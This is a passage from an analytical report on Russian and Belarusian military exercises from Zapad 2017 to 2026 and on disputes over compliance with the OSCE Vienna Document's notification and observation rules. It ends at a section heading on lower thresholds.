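Litzenberger calls Western fears about the size of Zapad a direct consequence of Russia's lack of transparency, and the sequence of events supports his view. For most of 2017, outsiders had no credible troop number. They knew of an unexplained order for 4,162 wagons and public statements by Russian commanders about whole divisions, and they remembered Georgia in 2008 and Crimea in 2014. The full declaration appeared less than three weeks before the exercise, when 100,000 was already the standard figure in the West. Few people believed the declared total because Russia had announced implausibly low ones for earlier exercises.

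Russia's publicity made matters worse. On the first day of the exercise, a Russian announcement suggested that the whole 1st Guards Tank Army was moving towards Belarus, and the Belarusian Defence Ministry had to deny it. Kofman blames incompetence. He suspects that press officers released texts written for an earlier, larger version of the plan, which might also explain why Russia ordered many more wagons than it used. (Laaneots reports instead that Belarus allowed only 400 wagons, but Kofman sees no evidence that Belarus turned Russian troops away.) Giles, by contrast, thinks that a frightened Europe suited Moscow, and that Russia stayed silent about the scale of the exercise and let Western media spread the alarm.

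NATO governments are also partly to blame. Russian secrecy forced them to estimate, but it doesn't explain why ministers chose a round number without giving their evidence, or why NATO was still using that number in late October. Giles notes that their armed forces prepared calmly for Zapad, in contrast to politicians' statements.

The forecasts then became useful to Moscow. During the exercise the Belarusian Defense Ministry told reporters that the figure of 100,000 "absolutely does not correspond to reality", according to Interfax's *Belarusian Defense Ministry dismisses allegations about 100,000 servicemen* (2017). The ministry was right. When the troops went home and the higher estimates proved wrong, Russia presented this as proof that Western concern was anti-Russian hysteria, as it had said from the start. Chatham House's *Five Things to Know About the Zapad-2017 Military Exercise*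 (2017) concluded within days that the Kremlin could now credibly say the West had overreacted.

Under the Vienna Document, it would have been enough to show that 13,000 people took part, not 100,000. By arguing over the larger number, NATO let Russia win the public dispute without explaining how many soldiers had been at Luzhsky, Strugi Krasnye and Pravdinsky.

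## Zapad 2021, Allied Resolve 2022 and Zapad 2025

For Zapad 2017, Russia gave the public and the other States the same figure, 12,700 troops. For Zapad 2021, it gave the public a figure of about 200,000 people but declared only 6,400 for the purposes of the Vienna Document. Russia and Belarus again declared low numbers for Allied Resolve in February 2022 and for the Belarusian part of Zapad 2025. The Russian troops who gathered for Allied Resolve went on to invade Ukraine, while the Belarusian part of Zapad 2025 was about as small as Belarus had said.

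| | Zapad 2021 | Allied Resolve 2022 | Zapad 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total given to the public | About 200,000 | No exact total | None beforehand; 100,000 on the last day |
| Strength declared under the Vienna Document | 12,800 in Belarus; 6,400 Russians in Russia | Below 9,000 | 6,850 in Belarus; no known figure for Russia |
| Outside estimates | 5,000 to 7,200 Russians in Belarus, against 2,500 declared | 30,000 to 46,000 Russians in Belarus | About 7,000 in Belarus; up to 30,000 in all |
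| Invited to watch | Attachés, but none from NATO at the main Russian event | Attachés in Minsk, Lithuania and Latvia | All 56 other States, in Belarus only |

### Zapad 2021: 200,000 participants, 6,400 of them counted

Two days before Zapad 2021 began, Gavrilov (2021) told the Forum for Security Co-operation in *On the “Zapad-2021” joint strategic exercise* that up to 200,000 personnel would take part in Russia and Belarus. He said the number covered by the Vienna Document would not exceed 6,400 on Russian territory. Russia had publicly announced a large total for Kavkaz 2020, but never before for a Zapad exercise.

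The difference arises partly because each government, as in 2017, treated the activity on its own soil as a separate exercise. Belarus declared 12,800 troops for its territory, including 2,500 Russians and 50 Kazakhs, according to *The Zapad-2021 exercises. Russian strategy in practice* (2021), a forecast from the Centre for Eastern Studies (OSW) in Warsaw. That total was 200 short of the threshold for observers.

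Moscow counted only some of the participants in the part of the exercise held in Russia. In *On the outcome of the “Zapad-2021” exercise in September 2021* (2021), the Russian delegation to the OSCE said that the 6,400 were the personnel of Russian units "covered by the Vienna Document". It said that the Russian phase had no more than 9,000 troops, including the foreign contingents, and that Russia therefore did not have to invite observers.

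Together, the two parts come to at most 21,800 people. That leaves about 178,000 whom Russia included in its public total but not in its Vienna Document count. Russia did not explain in either statement who they were. Many may have been sailors, aircrew, garrison staff or members of other ministries' forces, who don't count under the Vienna Document. The public total may also include people who trained at other times, since OSW dates the first joint drills on the training grounds to July and Gavrilov did not expect the last troops home until mid-October.

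The US Mission to the OSCE's *AOB Statement on Russian ZAPAD-21* (2021) quotes another explanation from the Russian Defence Ministry, that no more than 6,400 people would take part in manoeuvres "under a single operational command". On this reading, Russia could avoid inviting observers by dividing its troops among enough commands.

The Americans asked what Russia meant by the phrase, and why Zapad as a whole was not one exercise under one command. They also asked why Russia had not forecast an exercise of 200,000 people by November 2019, as the rule for exercises of more than 40,000 troops requires. They noted that Russia's formal notification had given a third figure, approximately 7,500 troops. (The extra 1,100 may have been foreign contingents.)

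Russia's October briefing did not define the phrase, but the delegation said that the chiefs of the two countries' general staffs had directed the exercise and that it had followed a single scenario. If the two chiefs gave the troops their missions, the 12,800 in Belarus and the 6,400 in Russia belonged to one exercise of 19,200, and by their own figures Russia and Belarus had to invite the other States to observe it. However, the director of an exercise might only set the scenario and judge the results, so the briefing does not quite prove that the troops were under a common command.

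It is harder to explain away Gerasimov's statement that 20,000 troops took part in the events of 13 September at Mulino, a training ground east of Moscow. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *Exercise Zapad 2017 versus Zapad 2021* reports his figure, which is more than twice the maximum that Russia gave the OSCE for all nine of its training grounds. The event would fall below the 13,000-troop threshold only if more than 7,000 of the 20,000 were airmen or others who do not count towards it.

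There is also evidence that the Belarusian part was larger than declared. Taranov (2025), in *Russia and Belarus Decrease Parameters of Zapad-2025 Joint Military Exercise*, uses railway wagon counts from the monitoring site Belzhd.info. Russia sent 100 passenger wagons to Belarus for Zapad 2021, enough for 5,000 to 7,200 soldiers. Replacing the declared 2,500 Russians with this range brings the Belarusian part to between 15,300 and 17,500. The estimate assumes that the wagons were full and that all the passengers were in the field at the same time.

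The total of 200,000 is as doubtful as the 6,400. Gavrilov announced 760 pieces of heavy equipment for the whole exercise, or one for every 263 people. In 2017 the two governments had declared one for every 19. At that ratio, 760 pieces would correspond to about 14,000 people. OSW concludes that support units made up an unusually large share of the exercise, and that the true force was at least 400,000. A simpler explanation is that the ministry counted people generously but left some weapons out of its count. The Estonian service repeats the figure of 200,000 without saying how it checked it.

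The equipment figures also fall just below the thresholds that require observers, which are 300 tanks and 250 artillery pieces. The 760 pieces included 290 tanks and 240 artillery pieces, all of which OSW assigns to Russia alone. If that is correct and the two parts were one exercise, the 140 tanks and 110 artillery pieces in Belarus would bring the totals to 430 and 350, well above both thresholds.

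The Moscow Times (2021) reported that NATO said it had received no invitation to observe. But TASS (2021) reported that attachés from 18 countries, seven of them NATO members, watched Russian and Belarusian troops at the Obuz-Lesnovsky range in Belarus. Russia brought 134 foreign representatives to Mulino on 13 September, including attachés from 34 countries, but left out attachés from NATO countries. The Russian delegation said it did so because NATO had not invited Russian attachés to its own exercise, Defender Europe 2021. The officers most likely to dispute the count were therefore absent from Mulino, where Gerasimov said 20,000 troops had trained.

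The threshold still influenced what Russia told other governments about the size of its exercises, though it no longer restrained what Russia told the public. Moscow sent its notification on 30 July, exactly 42 days before the start, and its diplomats later returned to the Forum to argue that Russia had complied in full.

### Allied Resolve 2022: from readiness check to invasion

Allied Resolve, which some sources translate as Union Resolve, began in January 2022 as a check of the joint reaction force of Russia and Belarus. Russian troops started to arrive in Belarus by rail on 14 January, and the check was to end with an exercise there from 10 to 20 February. On 24 February, Russian troops crossed from Belarus into Ukraine and advanced towards Kyiv.

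The two governments said the exercise would not exceed certain limits, which by Taranov's account were simply the notification thresholds for troops and heavy weapons. He gives the declared Russian share as 2,500. *Russia Claims Its Military Drills Don't Violate the Vienna Document* (Suciu, 2022) reports that Russia's ambassador in Minsk, Boris Gryzlov, said the force was within a cap set by the Vienna Document and that nobody needed to worry. However, the thresholds do not cap the size of an exercise, and a force below them may still be dangerous.

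On 14 February, at a meeting that the three Baltic states had requested, the Belarusian delegation to the OSCE repeated the claim that the exercise was too small to require notification (*Statement by the delegation of Belarus*, 2022). Belarus could have argued that a readiness check was exempt from the 42 days' notice, but it relied on the size of the exercise. It presented its other steps as voluntary: a notice sent on 8 February, briefings, press tours, and invitations to the attachés in Minsk and to representatives of Lithuania and Latvia. It had received no reply to the invitations. The delegation pointed out that the exercise was not taking place on the Lithuanian or Latvian border, but did not mention the border with Ukraine.

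Outside estimates were several times higher. Suciu cites reports of some 30,000 troops at five training ranges and four airfields. Taranov counts 638 passenger wagons from Russia, enough for about 32,000 to 46,000 soldiers, and 6,821 flatcars for equipment. Russia used six times as many wagons as it had for Zapad 2021, which had a higher declared strength in Belarus. Even if half the passenger seats were empty, the Russians alone would have exceeded the threshold for observers, provided that they were land troops under one command. Many came from the Eastern Military District, which lies outside the zone, so moving them into the zone may also have required notice.

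The exercise explained why the troops were in Belarus, and its end date implied that they would leave. By the time Belarus sent its voluntary notice, the military trains had been running for more than three weeks. On 20 February, when the exercise was due to end, the Belarusian defence minister, Viktor Khrenin, announced that the check would continue. The troops were already in place when Russia invaded Ukraine four days later, and the same railway kept supplying them. By 11 April Russia had used 11,889 wagons for military cargo.

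Other governments knew the force was large even without an honest declaration. At an OSCE meeting on 18 February, which Russia did not attend, the United States estimated that Russia had between 169,000 and 190,000 personnel in and near Ukraine, up from about 100,000 on 30 January. *Use and abuse of international law* (Lehti, 2023) quotes the statement, whose estimate includes troops in Belarus, in Crimea, along the border and in eastern Ukraine. Governments disagreed about the purpose of the build-up. French intelligence also saw it, but thought an invasion too costly to be likely.

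The number of troops could not settle that disagreement, because 30,000 soldiers could have been preparing either to go home or to attack. Observers might have helped a little more by asking why units were carrying so much ammunition or were camped so far from the ranges. But commanders can keep an attack order from their own soldiers until the last night, and observers would have seen only what the hosts had prepared for them.

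The false declaration itself also gave other governments little indication of Russia's plans, because Russia had made many implausible declarations for exercises that ended peacefully. In 2017, for example, it probably exceeded its declared strength too, and the troops went home. This record doesn't support Taranov's argument that any excess over the declared strength in future exercises would indicate that Russia and Belarus were preparing to escalate.

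In this case the threshold had no visible effect on the force, and officials used it only to describe a build-up of tens of thousands of troops as small.

### Zapad 2025: the plan shrinks

Belarus at first planned Zapad 2025 as an exercise that other States would have a right to observe. In October 2024, after a visit by Russia's new defence minister, Andrei Belousov, the Belarusian official Valery Revenko said the exercise would involve more than 13,000 troops. In December Belarus informed all the other States of the exercise. In February 2025 Revenko called it "large and observable", TASS reported.

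According to Taranov, Revenko said Belarus would not invite observers from countries that had failed to host Belarusian observers, and he named Poland, Latvia and Estonia. The Vienna Document does not allow a host to exclude countries for this reason.

In May, Belarus and Russia announced a smaller exercise, further from the western border. Revenko said they had almost halved the number of troops, so observation was no longer mandatory, but Belarus would still invite observers, according to BelTA's *Belarus’ Defense Ministry to invite foreign observers to Zapad 2025* (2025). On 31 July, Belarus sent details and invitations to all 56 other States. It declared 6,850 participants, Revenko said in BelTA's *Set of measures taken by Belarus to make Zapad 2025 army exercise* (2025). Doubling that gives 13,700, so the original plan may have been only slightly above the observation threshold. Taranov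 puts the original plan at 22,000 to 26,000, which would mean a much deeper cut than Revenko described.

Minsk said it wanted to reduce tension. Taranov and Lithuania's State Security Department attribute the small size to the war in Ukraine, where Russia needed its troops. RUSI's *Wartime Zapad 2025 Exercise* also stresses the war's toll, but adds that Russia and Belarus deliberately kept the official numbers below the observation threshold, as Russia had done since at least 2013. That motive is hard to reconcile with Belarus's conduct, since its officials had promised for seven months to exceed the threshold and invited everyone even after the cut. The shortage of Russian troops is the better explanation. By 10 September, Russia had sent 88 railway wagons to Belarus, compared with 1,286 for Zapad 2021.

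Unusually, outside estimates for Zapad 2025 largely agreed with the declared strength. iSANS's *Zapad-2025 joint strategic drills in Belarus* gives a figure of up to 7,000 troops in Belarus, about 1,000 of them Russian. The Lithuanian forecast was 8,000, including 2,000 Russians. All these figures are below the notification threshold of 9,000, so Belarus did not have to announce the exercise, let alone admit observers.

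### The Russian part of Zapad 2025

Moscow was much less open. When the exercise began on 12 September, nobody had published an official total for the two countries, according to Meduza's *Russia and Belarus begin military exercises near NATO borders* (2025). Lithuania expected about 30,000 people in total, which would put some 22,000 in Russia. On the last day, Vladimir Putin said at Mulino that 100,000 servicemen were taking part at 41 training grounds, with about 10,000 weapons and pieces of equipment, according to TASS's *Goal of Zapad exercises is to practice defense of Union State* (2025).

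*Zapad 2025* (2025), from the Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM), treats Putin's figure as proof that Russia and Belarus had deliberately understated the size of the exercise, although it also suggests that he manipulated the data. The figure doesn't show that Belarus understated anything, because Belarus had declared only the troops on its own territory. Lithuania's State Security Department (VSD) kept to its own estimate afterwards. Its *During the strategic exercise Zapad 2025 Russia applied lessons learned in Ukraine* says that up to 30,000 people took part and that Putin very probably exaggerated to deter other countries and display strength, but it doesn't explain how the VSD reached its number.

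Russia's diplomats also used a smaller figure than Putin's. Eight days later, Bushuev (2025) told the OSCE in *Russia’s military transparency and NATO countries’ provocative military activities* that several NATO exercises with a common concept, involving some 60,000 people, were almost ten times the size of the Russian-Belarusian one. This implies that Zapad had six or seven thousand participants, which is the Belarusian figure. By Putin's count, Zapad was larger than all those NATO exercises combined. Bushuev also added separate NATO exercises into one total, which Russia objects to when others do it to Zapad.

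His complaint about Poland has more substance. A Polish deputy defence minister had spoken of 30,000 participants in the exercise Iron Defender 2025, but Bushuev said Poland had reported about 8,000 to the OSCE. Poland may have left out sailors and airmen, as Sweden did in 2017. Still, the gap resembles the one the Americans asked Russia to explain in 2021.

Russia probably sent no notification for its part of Zapad 2025. In 2021 its diplomats gave the date of that year's notification to show that Russia had complied. When EU officials called for compliance in 2025, Bushuev mentioned the Belarusian invitations but no Russian notification. He listed Western breaches of the Vienna Document and said that Russia had been obliged to take countermeasures. If the Lithuanian estimate is right and most of the participants in Russia were land troops under one command, Russia should have notified the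 other participating States and invited them to observe.

### Who came to watch in 2025

Officials from 23 countries, including three NATO members (Hungary, Turkey and the United States), watched a stage of the exercise on 15 September at the 227th training ground, near Barysau in central Belarus. Most other NATO and EU states ignored the invitation. The Belarusian delegation in Vienna said that some NATO attachés had cancelled at the last moment on instructions, according to TASS's *Minsk sees Europe coming to understand need for contacts with Belarus* (2025).

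The two American attachés attended as part of a programme for distinguished visitors, according to Euromaidan Press' *US military officers attend Zapad-2025 exercises in Belarus for first time* (2025). Pozirk's *US diplomat monitors Zapad-2025 drill in Minsk region* (2025) reported that Khrenin promised them the best seats and a view of everything that interested them. Washington attributed the visit to its improving relations with Minsk. The attachés saw a display on one day at one range, from which they could learn little about the exercise's total size.

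An official from the OSCE's Conflict Prevention Centre had the best opportunity to check the count. Revenko said Belarus let the official visit every unit and training area and talk to Belarusian and Russian soldiers. If so, the official had better access than the observers Belarus invited in 2017, but saw only the part of the exercise in Belarus, where nobody seriously disputed the numbers.

The other States could also have requested inspections in Belarus during the exercise. None did, according to the Belarusian delegation, which called this a missed opportunity. Western governments had spent years demanding more access to Zapad, so refusing it when Belarus offered more than the Vienna Document required weakened their case. Their absence is easier to understand because Belarus had used similar invitations in 2022 to make an invasion force look routine.

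By 2025 Belarus used the threshold mainly as a benchmark in its publicity. Officials could present the cut to below 13,000 troops as restraint, and the notices and invitations as generosity. It is hard to find any effect of the threshold in Russia.

### The Belarusian exercises of 2026

Belarus disclosed less about an exercise a year later. From 15 to 18 September 2026, its Western Operational Command held a command and staff exercise at ranges near the Lithuanian and Polish borders. Minsk did not disclose the number of troops and said only that the numbers of personnel and major weapons did not exceed the notification thresholds, according to Pozirk's *Belarus launches four-day drill near Lithuanian, Polish borders* (2026). Neither Pozirk's report nor Xinhua's *Command and staff exercise kicks off in Belarus* (2026) mentions a voluntary notice to the other States.

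The claim is plausible, since this kind of exercise mainly trains headquarters and the chief of the General Staff said it would involve no large troop movements. But Belarus had said the same about Allied Resolve, so other governments have little reason to be reassured. In 2025 those governments had received a troop number for Zapad and voluntary notice of a snap readiness check.

On 12 October President Lukashenko ordered a surprise test of a mechanised brigade in Hrodna, near Poland. Pozirk's *Belarus hosts several exercises, including surprise drill near border with Poland* (2026) reports that two exercises with Russia and other allies were under way in Belarus at the same time, involving just over 1,500 troops in total. A single brigade does not meet the Vienna Document's structural condition for notification, and the allied exercises were far too small to require it.

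There is no public evidence that Belarus or Russia notified any exercise in 2026, including Russia's nuclear exercise in May, although States seldom publish their notifications. If Belarus held no notifiable exercise that year, it still had to announce a smaller one. The September exercise would have been an obvious choice, but Belarus was free to choose another.

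## Whether Russia broke the rules or used them

Western governments and analysts accuse Russia of breaching the Vienna Document's text by declaring a single exercise as several or by giving a false number of troops. A separate accusation is that Russia keeps to the text but breaches its purpose, using the exemptions and definitions so routinely that other States learn almost nothing about its large exercises. The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI made this distinction in its 2017 yearbook, listing claims that states did not comply alongside claims that "the manner of compliance" defeated the document's objectives.

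The two accusations need different evidence. To prove a breach of the text, a government has to show how many land troops were in the field on a given day and who commanded them. To prove the second accusation, it only has to show that other States were rarely able to observe a large Russian exercise properly. The Helsinki Commission (2018) says observation is meant to let other States verify that exercises are "inherently inoffensive".

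The Vienna Document is a political commitment, so the separate 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties does not cover it. That convention requires states to interpret treaties in good faith and in the light of their purpose. If the Vienna Document were a treaty, a reading that left one of its rules with nothing to apply to would probably fail that test, and the accusation that Russia exploited the rules could strengthen the accusation that it broke them.

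### The American findings, year by year

The US State Department reports to Congress every year on whether other countries keep their arms control promises. Its *2020 Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2020) explains that the department reserves the word "violation" for legally binding agreements. The department describes a State that breaks a political commitment as "not adhering" to it, and uses only the word "concerns" where the facts or the rules are unclear. Because these terms have distinct meanings, changes in the department's wording on Russia matter.

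| Published | Year covered | Finding on Russia | Exercises and troop movements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2018 | Selective implementation raises concerns about adherence | Unclear whether any exceeded the thresholds |
| 2020 | 2019 | Selective implementation raises concerns about "readiness to provide transparency" | No charge about size |
| 2022 | 2021 | Selective application of the document | Russia did not answer Ukraine's questions about the build-up |
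| 2023 | 2022 | Failed to adhere to numerous commitments | Russia did not notify its build-up or invite observers |
| 2024 | 2023 | Withheld its annual data | No new charge; those from 2022 unresolved |
| 2025 | 2024 | Did not adhere | Russia sent no calendar of exercises |

Russia was already objecting to the phrase "selective implementation" in April 2016, before the table appeared. The phrase can mean either that Russia ignored some provisions or that it exploited the ones that suited it.

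Washington stayed vague because it could not tell how many troops had exercised together. In September 2018 Russian media reported a series of 30 battalion exercises at 15 ranges in the south, involving more than 45,000 personnel over about six weeks. The State Department (2019) could not tell whether this was one activity under one command, or whether 45,000 was the largest number at one time or the sum of all the exercises. An average exercise would have had 1,500 people, so if the army held them in turn, it may never have come near the notification threshold of 9,000. The department also conceded that Russia was under no obligation to explain figures in the press.

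It also could not determine whether Azerbaijan, which had announced exercises of up to 25,000 people that year, had reached the threshold for land troops. It did fault Azerbaijan for not announcing at least one smaller exercise, a yearly duty that anyone can check without counting soldiers. Russia had met that duty with a staff exercise of up to 3,500 troops.

The State Department's main complaint for 2021 was that Russia had not answered Ukraine's questions, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns*. Only after the invasion did it accuse Russia outright of failing to give notice of its forces and to invite observers.

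### The charge over February 2022

The State Department (2023) based this charge on paragraph 40.3.1, which covers concentrations of land forces. It could therefore count the battalions in an area without showing who had commanded an exercise. It counted 19 battalion groups in southern Belarus, 22 near Belgorod in Russia and 18 in Crimea. Assuming about 750 soldiers in each group, it put the totals at roughly 14,300, 16,500 and 13,500 troops, respectively.

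The conclusion hardly depends on the assumed figure of 750 soldiers per group. To stay below the notification threshold of 9,000, the groups near Belgorod would have needed fewer than 410 soldiers each, and an army about to invade does not deploy its battalions at around half strength. They would also have had to leave behind about a quarter of their armoured vehicles and more than a third of their artillery, because either alone could require notification.

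In its reply to Lithuania on 11 February, Belarus claimed that the exercise was below the thresholds and that, as a snap exercise, it was exempt from prior notice. The second claim is even weaker than the first, because the exemption covers only exercises that the troops involved are not told about in advance. Russian troops had been arriving by train for four weeks, and Belarus had announced the exercise to other governments two days before it began, so the troops almost certainly knew about it by then too.

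This charge, made against both countries, is the best-supported claim of a breach of the text. The two later findings are also well supported, because Russia does not deny the facts. It last sent its annual military data in December 2021. According to the State Department (2024), Russia justified this by saying that several States had suspended or altered their own implementation towards it. The department answers that many others, including the United States, had continued to send Russia their data. According to the State Department (2025), Russia gave the same reason in a letter of January 2024 and afterwards sent only quarterly summaries with no new content.

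Outsiders cannot check everything in these reports, because some findings appear only in secret versions. The Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* criticised the 2020 edition as a whole for offering little evidence, but that criticism applies less to the edition on 2022, which gives its unit counts and assumptions.

### What NATO and independent writers allege

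NATO has accused Russia both of exploiting the Vienna Document's rules and of breaking them. In 2015 Stoltenberg objected to Russia's snap exercises, which used a provision that NATO members had agreed to. NATO's spokeswoman implied a breach when she called all the Russian activity of September 2017 a single strategic exercise, since a single exercise of that size would have required observers. But under the Vienna Document, the test for a single exercise is whether one operational command directs it, not whether it is "strategic", and NATO did not publish evidence that one command had directed all the activity.

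Independent writers often fail to distinguish between breaking the rules and exploiting them. In War on the Rocks, Litzenberger accuses Russia of "gaming" the system, which suggests a clever use of the rules, and then of "non-observance" of them. Giles calls Russia's "persistent misreporting" of troop numbers an established way to evade its obligations. That is an accusation of breach, because reporting false numbers violates the rules rather than exploiting a loophole in them.

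Pál Dunay, an arms control scholar at the Marshall Center in Germany, wrote in 2017 that some activities in Europe showed an "intention to cheat". He thought they mattered more as communication between the main parties than for their direct strategic significance. This seems about right for the exercises up to then. The 2022 build-up did have direct strategic significance, although other governments knew its approximate size without any notification.

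### Russia's defence

Russia's most important argument is that its exercises had separate commands. In 2021 it counted only the 6,400 people who, it said, would train under a single operational command. There is a reasonable case for this reading. Military staffs commonly distinguish the operational level, at which an army or a group of armies fights, from the strategic level above it. Russia could argue that a strategic exercise has one strategic command over several operational ones, so no single operational command directs the whole exercise.

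But this reading would exempt an exercise because it was large. The Vienna Document has special limits for exercises of more than 40,000 troops, so its drafters must have thought that a single operational command could direct a force of that size. If every army or division counted separately, those limits would apply to almost nothing. The American reading, under which the test is who gives the troops their missions, fits the rest of the text better, though it doesn't settle who did so in any particular Russian exercise.

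Moscow also points out that the document expressly allows snap exercises, but the exemption only delays the notification. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Comment by the MFA of Russia on the US Department of State's* (2016) states that in 2015 Russia voluntarily sent the other States four notifications of surprise drills, with detailed parameters. If these were voluntary, Russia must have believed that none of the four drills reached the threshold above which notification is compulsory. Its two best-known inspections that year had public totals of about 80,000 and 95,000 people. For drills of that size, the defence therefore depends less on the snap exemption than on how Russia counts troops under separate commands.

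The ministry adds that Ukraine, the Netherlands and Turkey had carried out three inspections in the Russian regions bordering Ukraine and recorded nothing above the thresholds. This is evidence against claims that troops were secretly massed in the inspected places on those days, but inspectors at a declared site cannot detect whether a larger exercise has been split to stay below the thresholds.

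Russia and Belarus also stress the steps they took voluntarily. Russia briefed the other States on Vostok 2018, which took place outside the zone of application, and the State Department acknowledges that Russia did not have to. The Belarusian claim about Zapad 2017 is less convincing. According to Belarus.by, Belarus notified the exercise and invited its neighbours even though the exercise did not reach the document's parameters. The invitations were voluntary on the declared figures, but Belarus had to notify the exercise because it had declared 10,200 troops on its territory. Voluntary steps are also worth less when they replace required ones. Lithuania told Belarus in February 2022 that such measures "cannot replace the commitments undertaken under the Vienna Document", and Litzenberger dismisses Russia's one-day briefings for attachés as window dressing.

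Russia has a stronger case when it complains that NATO adds up unrelated activity. The State Department's 2019 report concedes that public totals may include many people who do not count under the Vienna Document, such as air defence crews and staffs who never leave their command posts. A large figure from a Russian general is therefore a reason to ask questions but does not by itself prove a breach.

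Most of the time, though, Moscow has denied the charge. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Comment by the Information and Press Department on the US Report* (2019) says that Washington had not even tried to substantiate its doubts about Russia's implementation. The criticism was fair as far as the public evidence went. But Russia held the missing facts and had not answered when the Americans asked for them in 2017 and 2018.

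### Russia's charges against NATO states

Russia's broadest counter-charge is that NATO also runs large linked exercises and declares the parts separately. The clearest evidence against this is Saber Guardian 2017, which involved about 25,000 troops in Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania. The three hosts could have treated each country's share as a separate exercise, as Russia and Belarus did with Zapad two months later, but the organisers admitted observers.

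Other cases are less clear. Poland publicly said that about 17,000 personnel took part in its exercise Dragon-17 in September 2017. Sweden, which was not yet in NATO, declared only part of Aurora 17, but the Vienna Document allowed it to leave out its navy and air force. The same rule may answer Bushuev's complaint about Poland's Iron Defender 2025, but Poland would have to give a breakdown of the forces involved to prove it.

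The closest NATO parallel to a Russian strategic exercise is Steadfast Defender 2024, a series of linked exercises held over several months in many countries. NATO announced about 90,000 troops for it. It was one exercise by the standard that NATO's spokeswoman applied to Zapad 2017, but under the Vienna Document it was one only if a single operational command directed the troops. Russia makes the same argument about its own exercises. However, NATO published the total beforehand, which Russia did not do for Zapad 2017 or Zapad 2025.

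Nobody has publicly shown that a NATO state split an exercise to avoid observers. The linked exercises show that a NATO state could do so, and Western governments would then have to defend it with the same argument about separate commands that they reject when Moscow makes it.

NATO also holds snap exercises, but much smaller ones. When the alliance first deployed its new rapid-reaction force to Poland, in June 2015, about 2,100 soldiers took part, fewer than a quarter of the number that requires notification.

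The complaint about rotating forces concerns a different agreement, the NATO-Russia Founding Act of 1997, in which NATO said it would not permanently station "substantial combat forces" in its new member countries. The Russian ministry accuses the United States of interpreting that phrase too flexibly as NATO builds up in the east. The multinational battalions that NATO began to rotate through Poland and the Baltic states in 2017 had roughly 1,000 soldiers each. Whether or not they comply with the Founding Act, a deployment of that size does not require notification under the Vienna Document.

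Some of Russia's complaints concern inspections. The ministry says that its inspectors in Bulgaria found several dozen US Marine Corps tanks, armoured vehicles and howitzers that nobody had mentioned at the briefing, and that their hosts would not let them leave their vehicle. It reports something similar in Spain. If the account is accurate, the hosts behaved badly, though the document allows them to keep inspectors away from sensitive points. The equipment was far below any threshold, so the incident is not evidence of hidden exercises. The American reports don't help to check the account, since the 2020 edition covers US compliance with agreements from biological weapons to Open Skies but has no heading for the Vienna Document.

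NATO states accepted Russian inspectors even when relations were poor. In April 2018, weeks after the poisoning of Sergei Skripal in England, Britain hosted a Russian team, according to the Ministry of Defence's *UK hosts Vienna Document visit from Russia* (2018). Poland's record is more awkward for the West because at the end of 2024 it still had an official pause on inspections because of COVID-19, as Russia did. The State Department had called Russia's use of this excuse unconvincing in its report on 2022, but it noted Poland's pause without criticism. Poland voluntarily hosted observers at one military activity in 2024.

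The Russian ministry also says that Ukraine did not apply the document to its forces in the Donbas in 2014 and 2015. If Ukraine concentrated more than 9,000 troops there without notice, it would also have failed the test that Washington applied to Russia in 2022, even though Ukraine was fighting on its own territory.

More recent complaints are about reciprocity. The Russian delegation to the OSCE (2025) acknowledged in June that the Forum's Estonian chair had sent it three requests to explain its missing data. Its list of grievances about Western conduct that year included the failure of Czechia and Ukraine to send it their annual calendars of exercises. These omissions weaken the Western position, but they came after Russia had invaded Ukraine and stopped sending its own data.

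### Why nobody could settle it

The Vienna Document does not provide a neutral body, which could have decided some of these questions. Governments raise complaints in the Forum for Security Co-operation, where every State, including the accused, has a veto. The Forum's journal for 3 May 2017 (OSCE, 2017) shows how the Forum usually handles a dispute. Russia's response to the State Department's 2016 report appears under "any other business", after an Estonian briefing on a coming exercise.

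The procedure for unusual military activities could not settle the question either. When Ukraine used it in the spring of 2021, Russia refused to answer and said it had no obligation to, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. It did accept a Swiss inspection in the Voronezh and Belgorod regions. In January 2022 it accepted a Latvian inspection near the Belarusian border but cancelled it ten days later, citing COVID-19. In February it told Ukraine that it was conducting no significant activity about which the document required information, and then did not attend the meetings.

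The text shows that Russia was wrong on this point. Paragraph 16 covers unusual and unscheduled activities that are militarily significant and sets no minimum number of troops, so a government cannot refuse to discuss such an activity because it is below the notification threshold. But no one had the authority to rule that Russia was wrong, and the State Department noted two years later that Russia had neither admitted wrongdoing nor promised to act differently.

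A court would have found it harder to rule on the phrase "single operational command", which the Vienna Document does not define. Even with an agreed definition, the court would have needed the General Staff's orders to apply it, and inspectors have no right to see those orders. The other States could not treat Russia's silence as an admission either, because the document has no rule shifting the burden of proof to the host.

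A body with the power to rule on compliance might not have changed Russia's conduct. The board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has that power over nuclear safeguards, and in June 2011 it found Syria in non-compliance for building an undeclared reactor. It referred the case to the UN Security Council, which took no action. A similar ruling on Zapad 2017 would at least have established whose troop count was right.

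### How strong the case is for the exercises before 2022

Zapad 2021 is the best evidence that Russia breached the text of the Vienna Document in an exercise that ended peacefully. The evidence comes from the Russian and Belarusian governments' own figures and statements. The only thing missing is proof that the chiefs of staff who directed the exercise also commanded the troops.

The case that Zapad 2017 broke the rules is a little weaker, because it depends on RUSI's estimates of unit strengths at the declared training grounds and on Kofman's report of a joint command over the area. A breach is still more likely than not, since the estimates are well above 13,000 troops. The evidence does not support the larger claim that 100,000 troops took part in a single exercise covered by the Vienna Document.

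The evidence on the surprise inspections is weaker. Their totals ranged from 80,000 to 150,000 people, so at least one probably still had enough land troops under one command after 72 hours to require observers, but nobody has shown this for a particular inspection. Calling an exercise without warning was lawful in itself, however often Russia did it.

The long absence of mandatory observers from Russia's major exercises is enough to support the accusation that Russia defeated the document's purpose, even without these missing facts. Russia's claim to have stayed within the rules, if true, does not refute that accusation.

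## Which changes to the text would have closed the gaps

If Russia complied with the Vienna Document as written, amending the text might have opened its exercises to observers. Every participating State had to agree to any amendment, and Russia refused. In October 2019 it told the others that it would consider changes only if NATO countries abandoned "their unfriendly policies".

The broadest amendments are in a package that 32 States proposed that month. The American statement in the OSCE's *928th Plenary Meeting of the Forum* (2019) lists its main ideas: lower thresholds, slightly more inspections by slightly larger teams, more openness about large snap exercises, and impartial fact-finding about unusual military activities. The sponsors' public statements give no figures, so anyone testing the package has to assume some.

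### Lower thresholds

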